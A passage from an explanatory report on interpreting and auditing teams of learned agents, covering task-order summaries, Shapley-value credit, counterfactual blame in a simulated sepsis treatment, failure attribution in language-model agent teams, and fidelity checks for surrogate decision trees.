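It then applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for shortening true-or-false formulas. When two cases differ in a single condition, that condition drops out:

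$$(R \land F \land O \land S) \lor (R \land \lnot F \land O \land S) = R \land O \land S$$

The method treats combinations that never occurred as cases without a rescue. A template then expresses the remaining certain conditions with "must" and the uncertain ones with "may". The resulting answer is that robots 1 and 2 must both take part, the obstacle must be gone, and someone may also need to check the stairs.

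A user can ask a "why not" question about a situation, such as "Why don't robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim when the team has only put out the fire?" The method compares that situation with the successful rescues and reports what is missing. In this example, the team must remove the obstacle and may need to check the stairs.

To answer "What do the robots do after the rescue?", the method collects the tasks that come directly after the rescue in any diagram and adds, as possibilities, any tasks whose order is unknown. In these two runs, no task definitely follows the rescue, but a robot may check the stairs.

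The "what next" answers can make the team seem more regular than it is. If a third run were added in which the robots fight the fire after the rescue, the method would list the fire as a task that follows the rescue, even though the robots had already put it out by then in the first run. One run is enough to make a task "certain", so each answer should include the number of runs that support it.

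### How small and how useful the answers are

In search and rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes on average, while the baseline, a set of separate graphs for each agent, had 534. This comparison favours the diagrams because each covers a single episode, while the baseline covers all 100. Diagrams for all 100 episodes would have about 800 nodes in total. Each diagram has one node per task plus the start, so its size is almost fixed in advance. The diagrams are far easier to read, but partly because each shows much less.

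Answers to "when" questions were also shorter. In the same setting, they had 9 certain and 2 uncertain conditions, compared with 54 for the baseline. The method was least helpful in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where all 153 conditions were uncertain. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to highly asynchronous execution. That answer is useless for predicting the robots' behaviour, but it is less misleading than the baseline's, which presented 267 conditions as certain.

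The researchers tested the summaries with 20 people, who answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. Participants saw a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans, instead of the diagrams. The result therefore supports presenting a diagram's content in that form, but does not show whether people can read the diagram itself.

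Another 21 people tested the answers to questions. With the new method's answers, they made significantly more correct predictions for "when", "why not" and "what" questions, and gave higher ratings on all seven measures, without taking longer. Part of the gain may be because at least some questions had "maybe" as a possible answer, and only the new method's answers identified which conditions were uncertain. Both groups were recruited through university mailing lists, and their average ages were about 23 and 24.

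### MEASE: a strategy the team can replay

Some teams have no obvious list of tasks to put in order. For these, *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the joint actions instead. It uses 1,000 recorded runs of each of several teams trained with QMIX, the method behind the sepsis team. In one scenario, four tanks in the strategy game StarCraft II fight their way to a target.

A memory network first stores each event as who acted, what they did and when. It merges similar events, then similar episodes, which reduced 37,647 tank events to 8,012 patterns and about 48 kinds of episode. The method next divides an episode into equal intervals and averages the actions in each. It keeps only actions that at least two agents share, and joins neighbouring intervals if they are identical. The result is a short script:

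| Steps | Shared actions | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Stay away from the enemy |
| 4–6 | South, north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Stay away from the enemy |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemy 1, then 4, 2 and 3 | Concentrate fire |

To test the script, Wai and colleagues had the tanks follow it instead of their trained policy. In the results section, the win rate is 93.2% for the script and 93.7% for the policy, so the script kept about 99.5% of the original win rate. The abstract reports 93% of the original performance, but that figure is the script's own win rate. Changing one of the script's spreading moves lowered the win rate to 88.1%, and removing all of them lowered it to 19.8%, which is good evidence that spreading out mattered.

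A fixed script can do this well only if the battles are much alike. The altered steps match the single-target tank scenario, which the researchers classify as having little randomness. They report no replay results for their two highly random scenarios, in which agents balance a ball or pass through a barrier. The script also gives times but no conditions, and the researchers list adding state information as future work. A dosing script like this would give every patient the same drugs at the same hours, regardless of how the patient responded.

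The filter is also a problem for medicine because it assumes interchangeable agents that choose from the same actions. A fluid agent and a vasopressor agent never take the same action, so keeping only shared actions would delete everything they do. Even for the tanks, the script does not show which ones went north.

In the user study, 31 people watched ten recorded battles, first without and then with the explanations. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which condensed 254 time steps into 60 intervals and also received favourable ratings. Neither study tested whether participants could predict what the tanks would do. Ratings are weak evidence that they could, since the charts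 in the 2022 study doubled the number of correct answers but barely changed the ratings.

### What a summary of a hospital team might look like

The following illustration applies the task-order method to an invented team of four agents treating one patient with sepsis. No such team exists. The fluid and vasopressor agents have one task in common, a joint review of the patient's blood pressure:

| Task | Agents | Known to come after |
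|---|---|---|
| First fluids | Fluid | – |
| Blood pressure review | Fluid and vasopressor | First fluids |
| First vasopressor dose | Vasopressor | First fluids, blood pressure review |
| Blood cultures | Testing | – |
| Lactate test | Testing | Blood cultures |
| First antibiotics | Antibiotic | – |

A clinician could compare this summary with current advice. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* lists giving fluids before vasopressors, and the summary shows that the team did so. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend taking blood cultures before giving antimicrobials, ideally. The summary cannot show whether the team did this, because the testing and antibiotic agents share no task that would link their logs. Timestamps from a common clock would show which came first.

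In the two-agent dosing example, a person would have to define the tasks, because the published method detects a completed task from the agents' rewards and changes of state, and the example's only reward comes at the end. Repeated treatments also need separate names, such as "second fluids". Otherwise the algorithm would merge them into one task, and the arrows could form a loop.

The names should also include the dose. "First fluids, then first vasopressor dose" is the recommended order, but it would fit both a cautious treatment and the harmful combination of two high doses.

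## Tracing a team's outcome to individual agents

A team can complete its tasks in the recommended order and still harm a patient. An investigator may want to know how much each agent usually contributes, whether a particular action changed this outcome, or where the failure began. The answers can involve different agents. An agent that controls fluids may save many patients on average but have made no difference to this one, and the failure may have begun with its partner.

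Researchers have developed separate methods for these questions and tested them in games, in simulators, including one of sepsis treatment, and on transcripts from teams of language models, but not on the care of real patients.

### How much an agent usually contributes

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. Suppose agents A and B score 10 together, A scores 4 alone, B scores 2 alone, and an empty team scores 0. If A joins first, it adds 4. If A joins after B, it adds 8, raising the score from 2 to 10. A's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 6. B adds 2 by joining first and 6 by joining second, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values add up to the team's score of 10.

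For a team of n agents, the formula averages over every order in which they could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

N is the whole team, S is a group that does not include agent i, and v(S) is that group's score. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value avoids counting the same harm twice. In the earlier dosing table, removing either drug from the harmful pair raises survival from 20% to 70%. Adding these two effects together gives 100 points of harm, but the combination is only 20 points worse than no treatment. The Shapley value gives each drug −10 points. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that both drugs are mildly harmful, when each raises survival by 30 points on its own.

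*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) applied Shapley values to teams of learned agents. In a chase game with three predators of different speeds, faster predators caught the prey more often and had higher Shapley values. In another game, six agents had to pick apples without exhausting the trees. One agent, which wandered around without picking anything, had a value close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's total stayed at about 450.

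Calculating exact values requires scoring every possible group of agents. With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, or 1,024 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty, and each group has to play many times because the games involve chance. Heuillet and colleagues therefore also estimated the values from a random sample of groups. For predators of equal speed, the estimates were within about 5% of the exact values on average. Even with sampling, the calculation for a team of five apple-pickers took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

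The values also depend on what replaces an absent agent. The researchers tried having the agent do nothing, act at random, or take a teammate's actions. In the apple game, the values from doing nothing and from using a teammate's actions differed by an average of 73.1 points per agent, a large difference for a team that scores 450. The researchers preferred doing nothing because random moves can cause damage, such as killing trees.

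In medicine, doing nothing is a treatment decision too. Team A from the first section gives high fluids and no vasopressor when blood pressure is low, so 70% of its patients survive. Its agents' Shapley values, in percentage points of survival, are:

| Replacement for an absent agent | Fluid agent | Vasopressor agent |
|---|---|---|
| No dose | 30 | 0 |
| No dose or a high dose, at random | 5 | 15 |

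An agent's Shapley value depends on what replaces the agent when it is treated as absent. Suppose a vasopressor agent prevents a harmful combination of treatments by withholding its drug. It gets no credit if the replacement also gives no dose, but most of the credit if the replacement gives a random dose. Anyone reporting Shapley values should therefore name the replacement. In a hospital, the most informative replacement may be the dose that clinicians would normally give.

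Heuillet and colleagues stress that these values are averages over many runs, so they cannot explain a single episode or a particular action.

### Which agent matters at a given moment

An agent's importance can change from one step to the next. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, define it as the change in the team's reward when the agent acts at random. Testing every combination of agents and steps would take too long, so they train a "masking agent" for each agent, which decides at every step whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. The masking agents learn to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to the original. The agents whose actions they seldom replace are the important ones.

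The method needs a simulator, but it uses only the agents' observations and actions, not their networks or central critic.

The researchers tested the method on seven tasks in StarCraft battles, simulated football and navigation games. At each step, they randomised the action of the agent rated most important and compared the change in reward with the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. The method beat all three alternatives on every task, by 11% to 118%. In a battle with 27 agents, some of the alternatives did about the same as picking at random, or worse.

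The ratings also helped improve play. When the most important agent was in a familiar situation, the researchers replaced its action with one from an earlier high-scoring episode. In one football task, this raised the average reward by 1.44, while the same replacement guided by the other methods raised it by at most 0.07. In a survey of 36 people, 75% found the method's choices closer to their intuition than those of the alternatives, but only 58% thought it helped identify flaws in the team's strategy.

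The masking agents learn to avoid any change in reward, whether up or down, so an agent can get a high importance rating because its actions help or because they cause serious harm.

### Whether a different action would have saved the patient

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) studied individual failures in a simulator where an AI and a clinician jointly treat a patient with sepsis. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and glucose, and one patient in five has diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

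The clinician is also a program, and the researchers computed its treatment policy from the simulator's true probabilities. They computed the AI's policy from a version of the simulator in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worked worse, so the AI recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would. A "trust" setting determines how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations. This setting is the same in every state, whereas a real clinician would probably override the AI more often when a patient was deteriorating.

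For a run that ended in the patient's death, the method infers which chance events could have produced the run, changes one action, and replays the run with the same chance events. It does this 100 times. If the patient survives in 82 replays, the *total counterfactual effect* of the change is 0.82.

This figure can be misleading about the AI. A different recommendation might rescue the patient only because the clinician would have rejected it and chosen something better. To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three versions of events:

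1. They change the AI's recommendation, let both agents respond, and record the clinician's decisions.
2. They take the AI's recommendations from the original run.
3. They replay the run with the AI's original recommendations and the clinician's decisions from step 1.

Any improvement in the last version must come from the clinician's decisions. The researchers call it the *clinician-specific effect*.

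The experiment used 100 failed runs at each level of trust and the 9,197 alternative actions that had a total effect of at least 0.8. With trust set at 0.6, almost 40% of the alternative AI recommendations also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the clinician's changed decisions would probably have saved the patient even if the AI had changed nothing. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. An older measure still gave a nonzero effect through a clinician who never intervened.

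A later paper by the same group, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the whole effect among the AI, the clinician and the patient's condition. In its main example, the clinician follows the AI's advice at step 10 and gives antibiotics with ventilation, and the treatment fails. Giving a vasopressor instead of ventilation would have had an 82% chance of success.

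To divide this effect, the researchers first let only the agents' later decisions change, as if the patient's body had not responded to the new treatment. That produces an effect of about 0.374. Letting the patient's condition change as well adds the other 0.446. They then use the Shapley value to split the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. The paper's figures imply these shares:

| Route from the new treatment to survival | Share of the effect |
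|---|---|
| Change in the patient's condition | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | 19.1% |

The order of the calculation affects the result. Any benefit that needs both a changed patient and changed decisions counts towards the patient's condition, because that part is calculated second.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 600 failed runs and 8,728 alternative actions. Adding the clinician's and the AI's separate effects gave totals that were wrong by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always summed to the correct total.

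All of these results depend on assumptions that patient data cannot confirm. Suppose the survival rate is 50% both with and without a drug. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save every patient who would have died without it and kill every patient who would have lived. Both explanations fit the data, but the chance that the drug would have saved someone who died untreated is zero under the first and 100% under the second.

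Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming *noise monotonicity*. They rank the possible values of each variable and assume that a higher random draw never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever the treatment. In the drug example, this assumption selects the explanation in which the drug makes no difference. They also assume that no hidden factor affects two variables at once. An unrecorded sign of decline that the clinician noticed would break that second assumption, because it could influence both the treatment and the outcome.

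In a simpler game where the researchers knew the true causes, a wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate. The overall patterns in the sepsis results held under five other randomly chosen rankings, which is reassuring about the averages. But someone investigating one patient's death would still need to check how much that patient's result depends on the ranking.

### Where a failure began

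The first agent to behave abnormally may be reacting to another agent's mistake. Suppose a fault makes the fluid agent give too little fluid. Its behaviour may look steady while the patient's blood pressure drifts into a range where the vasopressor agent's policy is unstable. An alarm that monitors both agents would then flag the vasopressor agent first.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, developed a method for finding the true source, which they call Patient-0. It begins by measuring how fragile each agent's current choice is:

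$$J(o) = -\ln \pi(a^* \mid o), \qquad L = J(o+\eta) - \big(J(o) + \nabla J(o) \cdot \eta\big)$$

Here a* is the action the agent currently prefers, o is its observation and η is a small change to that observation. J rises as the agent becomes less likely to choose a*. L is the gap between the actual value of J after the change and a linear forecast of it. If the forecast is 0.15 but a slightly lower blood pressure reading cuts the probability of the preferred dose to 0.6, J is 0.51 and L is 0.36. The method learns each agent's normal range of L from runs without faults and flags the first agent to exceed its range.

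The method then checks whether a teammate caused the problem. The central critic shows how strongly each teammate's action affects the flagged agent's value, and whether that effect speeds up or levels off as the action changes further. The method looks for teammates that were behaving unusually at moments when their effect was speeding up. It moves to the strongest such teammate and repeats the search until it finds no stronger source. If training did not produce a suitable critic, the researchers fit one to recorded runs.

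In one run with five agents, the researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 triggered the first alarm at step 7, but the search correctly traced the problem to agent 3.

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 500 episodes of a navigation game, with teams of three and five agents, and on 100 episodes of a three-against-three battle in StarCraft II. The first alarm identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the game and the training method. Tracing back raised the accuracy to between 88.2% and 99.4%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three agents and 20% with five.

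The maps of how a failure spread are less reliable. To test them, the researchers forced the same kind of bad action at two moments, one when the method rated an agent's influence as high and one when the rating was low. In the navigation game, the affected teammate stayed unstable for longer after the high-influence moment in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft the figures were only 55% and 60%, against 50% by chance.

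The failures were also artificial, since the researchers created them by making one agent take its worst available action. The method assumes that every failure has a single source, but at the hospital that replaced team A's vasopressor agent, no agent failed first.

### Teams of language models

When a team of language models fails, the investigator has a written transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Step accuracy* measures how often a method finds that step, and *agent accuracy* measures how often it names the right agent, which is easier because an agent may speak many times.

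The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs on tasks such as answering questions and debugging code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results on it in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They train a filter on successful runs, use it to pick out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, and give these and their neighbouring steps to a language model to judge. Their best combination named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. On the longer transcripts from hand-built teams, step accuracy was only 31.0%.

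Language models do worse without such help. GPT-5 alone found the right step in 16.3% of cases. *ReCast* (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, check transcripts one step at a time, and the model's step accuracy ranged from 16% to 32% across four sets of results. Neither paper tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

A common error is to blame the agent that reports the failure. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a web search in which the last agent reports finding nothing because an earlier agent made the query too narrow. Their method, which combines Shapley values with simulated corrections, reached a step accuracy of up to 36.2% in their own tests and 30.4% in those of Zhang and colleagues.

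Identifying both the faulty agent and the type of error it made is much harder than identifying the agent alone. Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) scored methods on this combined task in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, and the best score on Who&When was about 8 out of 100.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions, because people disagree about what the team should have done. One analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The researchers asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 transcripts. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

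The researchers then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and asked language models to produce similar rankings from several attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built teams and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made the models look worse than they are.

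The disagreement is good evidence that allowing only one correct label is often too strict. *DeFA* (2026) notes that a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, accepts several answers for some transcripts. But experts can also disagree because one missed something. A stronger test would be to correct each suspected step separately and rerun the team. If each correction alone leads to success, both attributions are valid, just as removing either drug from the harmful pair would have helped.

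None of these tests involved medical teams. Rerunning the seven agents' discussion of a cancer patient would show whether their recommendation changed, but not whether the patient would have survived.

### Causing harm and being to blame

An agent can cause harm without anyone being to blame. A clinician who gives the recommended dose to a patient with an undetectable allergy causes the reaction but does nothing wrong. Blame usually also depends on what the person knew, what they could have foreseen and what their job required.

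Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest one way to account for foresight. In their sepsis example, the clinician could be expected to predict how a treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. Leaving out the AI's 26.5% would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

That figure is better understood as an upper limit on the clinician's share of the blame, because it measures how much of the effect the clinician might have foreseen and rests on the assumption that choosing ventilation was a mistake. If ventilation was a reasonable choice given what the clinician knew at step 10, that share could be zero.

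The calculation also divides the whole outcome among the participants in the model. In the case of the replaced vasopressor agent, it would assign some of the harm to each dosing agent and none to the hospital, although the hospital combined the two agents without testing them together.

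## Checking that the explanation matches the agents

A rule, tree, summary or attribution can be clear and plausible but wrong about the agents. An explainer should therefore compare it with what the agents do, starting with the easiest checks. Comparing choices in recorded states requires only a log and the trained agents. Letting surrogates act requires a simulator, and testing stability requires fitting the surrogates several times. The experiments in this section come from games, control tasks and simulated robots, and most involve a single agent. The medical sources contain arguments but no tests.

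### One agent and its surrogate

The basic measure is fidelity on held-out states, which are states that played no part in fitting the surrogate:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi_i(s) = \pi_i(s)\big]$$

D is the held-out set, πᵢ is the agent's policy and π̂ᵢ is its surrogate. The bracket is 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Farooq and Iqbal used this formula for their drones, fitting the trees on 100,000 examples and checking them on another 20,000. With patient records, holding out whole patients is safer than holding out single steps, because neighbouring steps are often almost identical.

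Fidelity can be high even when the surrogate is useless. In the earlier log of 900 states with normal blood pressure and 100 with low, the expert policy gives fluids only when the pressure is low. A surrogate that never gives fluids has a fidelity of 90%.

The next check gives more weight to states where a mistake could cost more:

$$F_i^{w} = \frac{\sum_{s \in D} w(s)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi_i(s) = \pi_i(s)\big]}{\sum_{s \in D} w(s)}$$

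Here w(s) is VIPER's weight, the largest loss that one wrong action could cause. It was 5 for each normal state and 50 for each low one. The surrogate that never treats anyone now scores 4,500 out of 9,500, or 47%.

Even a weighted average can hide a rare fatal error. Suppose a surrogate is right in 999 of 1,000 states and chooses a lethal dose in the other. If that state has a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 5, fidelity is 99.9% and weighted agreement is still 98.2%. With twelve decisions per patient, roughly one patient in 83 would reach that state. A random test set of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 states. An explainer should therefore search for dangerous states and list every disagreement in a critical state instead of only averaging them.

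Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for how much harm a fidelity score leaves possible. If a surrogate disagrees with its network in a share ε of steps, and reaches a bad outcome with probability p̂, the network's own probability over H steps is at most:

$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

With a fidelity of 97.9% and runs of 200 steps, the formula adds 4.2 to a probability, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For one policy making twelve dosing decisions, the same fidelity would allow the probability of harm to rise by up to 25 percentage points. The bound assumes that every disagreement could be disastrous. In the drone tests, only 7% of disagreements happened within two grid cells of another drone, although that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the drones flew that close together.

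### The whole joint action

The explainer also has to count how often all the surrogates are right at once:

$$F_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi_i(s) = \pi_i(s)\big]$$

In the simulated football game, Kazhdan and colleagues reported fidelities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.84 for the surrogates of their three takers, but not how often all three surrogates were right at once. If the errors were independent, that would happen in about 49% of cases (0.86 × 0.68 × 0.84).

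Without that assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 38% to 68%. The three surrogates are wrong in 14%, 32% and 16% of cases. If these errors never coincide, at least one surrogate is wrong 62% of the time, which leaves 38%. If the errors of takers 1 and 3 occur only when taker 2's surrogate is also wrong, all three are right 68% of the time. In general:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - F_i)\Big) \;\le\; F_{\text{joint}} \;\le\; \min_i F_i$$

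The same calculation shows why larger teams need better surrogates. Farooq and Iqbal found that average fidelity fell only slightly as they added drones, but the implied joint fidelity falls much faster:

| Team | Fidelity per agent | All right, if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three football takers | 86%, 68%, 84% | 49% | 38–68% |
| Three drones | 98.2% | 94.7% | 94.6–98.2% |
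| Five drones | 97.9% | 89.9% | 89.5–97.9% |
| Seven drones | 96.8% | 79.6% | 77.6–96.8% |

Errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing situation can mislead several surrogates at once. This raises joint fidelity but can make the remaining mistakes worse. In the earlier borderline blood pressure state, one wrong dose lowered survival by 2 points and two wrong doses lowered it by 50. The explainer should therefore also calculate the average loss from the surrogates' joint choices:

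$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\Big(V(s) - Q\big(s, \hat\pi_1(s), \dots, \hat\pi_N(s)\big)\Big)$$

This calculation requires the central critic.

### Letting the surrogates act

A log of the agents doesn't cover the unfamiliar states that a surrogate's own mistakes can lead to. A surrogate that differs from its agent in 2% of familiar states has about a 22% chance of differing at least once in twelve independent decisions. The next check runs the surrogates in a simulator and asks the original agents what they would have done in each state:

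$$F^{\hat\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]\Big]$$

Here π and π̂ are the joint policies of the agents and the surrogates, and d_π̂ is the distribution of states that the surrogates reach. A large drop from the held-out score means the surrogates describe the agents well only while the agents are in control. That may be acceptable if the surrogates are used only to explain the agents, but not if they are meant to replace them.

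The explainer should then replace one agent at a time, then the whole team, and compare results using the performance ratios described earlier. Kazhdan and colleagues replaced all three takers together and reported no single replacements, so their results can't show whether taker 2's poor surrogate caused the slower play. Seven tests would show whether it did: three with one surrogate, three with two, and one with all three.

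A surrogate can do well in these tests without choosing the same actions as its agent. Team A treats low blood pressure with only fluids, and team B uses only a vasopressor. A perfect copy of team B, used as a surrogate for team A, would match team A's survival rate but get both agents' doses wrong whenever blood pressure is low. Similarly, the fixed script for the StarCraft tanks won almost as often as the trained policy, even though it did not respond to the battle at all.

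High fidelity doesn't guarantee good results either. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted simple surrogates to single agents playing two Atari video games. One surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played badly, while another with 54.7% fidelity outscored the agent it imitated. They fitted the surrogates to only 36 states in one game and 153 in the other, chosen because they lay near the boundaries between actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a later version of the method, instead used every state the agent visited.

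### Repeating the extraction

If a second extraction from the same agents gives a different explanation, the first may reflect chance. The explainer can fit K surrogates with different random seeds and calculate how often pairs of them agree:

$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi^{(j)}(s) = \hat\pi^{(k)}(s)\big]$$

Surrogates that make the same choices can still give different reasons. Suppose one tree for the fluid agent tests blood pressure and the vasopressor dose, and another tests heart rate and the vasopressor dose. If A and B are the sets of features they use, their overlap is:

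$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the two trees have equal fidelity, we can't tell from the log whether the agent relies on blood pressure or heart rate. Reporting only one tree would give a false impression of certainty.

Refitting an explanation with a different set of predicates tests whether the original set was adequate. In the drone study, the trees' fidelity rose from 89.4% with features about position and distance to 94.7% after Farooq and Iqbal added features about messages. The gain suggests that messages influence the drones' choices.

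### The right action for the wrong reason

Even 100% fidelity can't establish what a network relies on, because networks that behave identically can differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks on the same examples with different random seeds. They used model checking to find networks that chose the same actions in every state they could reach, and showed that the ranking of input features can still differ between such networks.

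Many researchers have tried to show this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested some plausible claims by changing the games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, saliency maps highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent were aiming at it. When the researchers moved the wall sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so it depended on the wall's location as well as the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score reduced the agent's performance by different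 amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more as they approached, but measurements showed no substantial relationship between highlighting and distance.

These experiments covered one kind of agent in two games, but they are good evidence that a saliency map should be a source of hypotheses to test and not an explanation. More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has tried to make saliency maps a more systematic tool for studying agents' attention. Researchers would still need an experiment to show that a consistent pattern of attention affects what the agent does.

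Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody independently knows how a trained network works, so there is no correct answer to check a saliency map against. They object similarly to fidelity, which measures agreement with "another black box". To provide a test with known answers, they rebuilt the Atari console as software that saliency methods can analyse. The software reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, but so far they have demonstrated it only with a small study of how the joystick affects the screen.

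*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) suggests a more practical check, which is to find two situations in which the system acts differently and see whether its explanation mentions anything that differs between them. Suppose two patients have low blood pressure, and the fluid agent gives a high dose to one and a low dose to the other, who is already receiving a vasopressor. If the explanation for the high dose mentions only blood pressure, it leaves out the reason for the difference.

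### What conversion to a tree can lose

Training a tree directly avoids the mismatch between a network and its surrogate. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* with SYMPOL, a method that adjusts the tree itself through reinforcement learning. They compared it with trees extracted from a trained network and with "soft" trees, which blend several branches during training and become ordinary trees afterwards.

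They measured the loss from conversion with Cohen's d, the difference between the average rewards before and after conversion divided by their typical spread. A value above 0.8 counts as large. The table also gives average rewards on three single-agent tasks, where higher is better:

| Policy | Conversion loss (d) | Pendulum | Moon landing | Grid with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | −0.02 | −323 | −57 | 0.953 |
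| Tree from network, depth 5 | 3.45 | −1,251 | −197 | 0.458 |
| Tree from network, depth 8 | 2.53 | −854 | −150 | 0.799 |
| Tree from soft tree | 3.13 | −1,343 | −221 | 0.381 |
| Original network | 0.31 | −191 | 241 | 0.760 |

The converted trees lost a great deal of performance, while SYMPOL lost essentially none because it involves no conversion. Even without this loss, SYMPOL did far worse than the network on the moon-landing task, though it did better in the grid with lava.

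Extracting a decision tree from a trained network can work better than training the tree directly. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) compared VIPER, an extraction method, with the paper's own direct method, limiting all trees to 16 leaves. On a simplified pendulum task, VIPER's trees scored −207, the directly trained trees −628, and the networks about −150. The performance lost by replacing a network with a tree therefore depends on the task and the extraction method, and an explainer has to measure it each time.

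### Whether to deploy the readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly could replace the model, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user may not know when. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features.

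One of SYMPOL's tests supports this position. An agent reliably reached a goal in a small grid, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted that by reading them. After training with varied positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that led the agent to look for the goal and solve the changed grids.

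Critics reply that readable models may perform worse. In Vos and Verwer's tests, one of the tree methods beat both neural networks in only 4 of 17 environments. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that no one type of policy offers the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. In medicine, worse performance could mean more deaths, so a developer can't dismiss it just because the model is easier to understand.

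A simple model can also be hard to understand because its features are complex. One of Qian and Zhao's trees for Ms. Pac-Man begins by testing whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283. That feature is one of 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network produced by compressing the screen. In their user study, 30 people worked out which action the tree would choose, but this only requires following the arithmetic, not knowing how it relates to ghosts or food. *ReShap* uses a language model to add descriptions of the surrogates, but these would need checking too.

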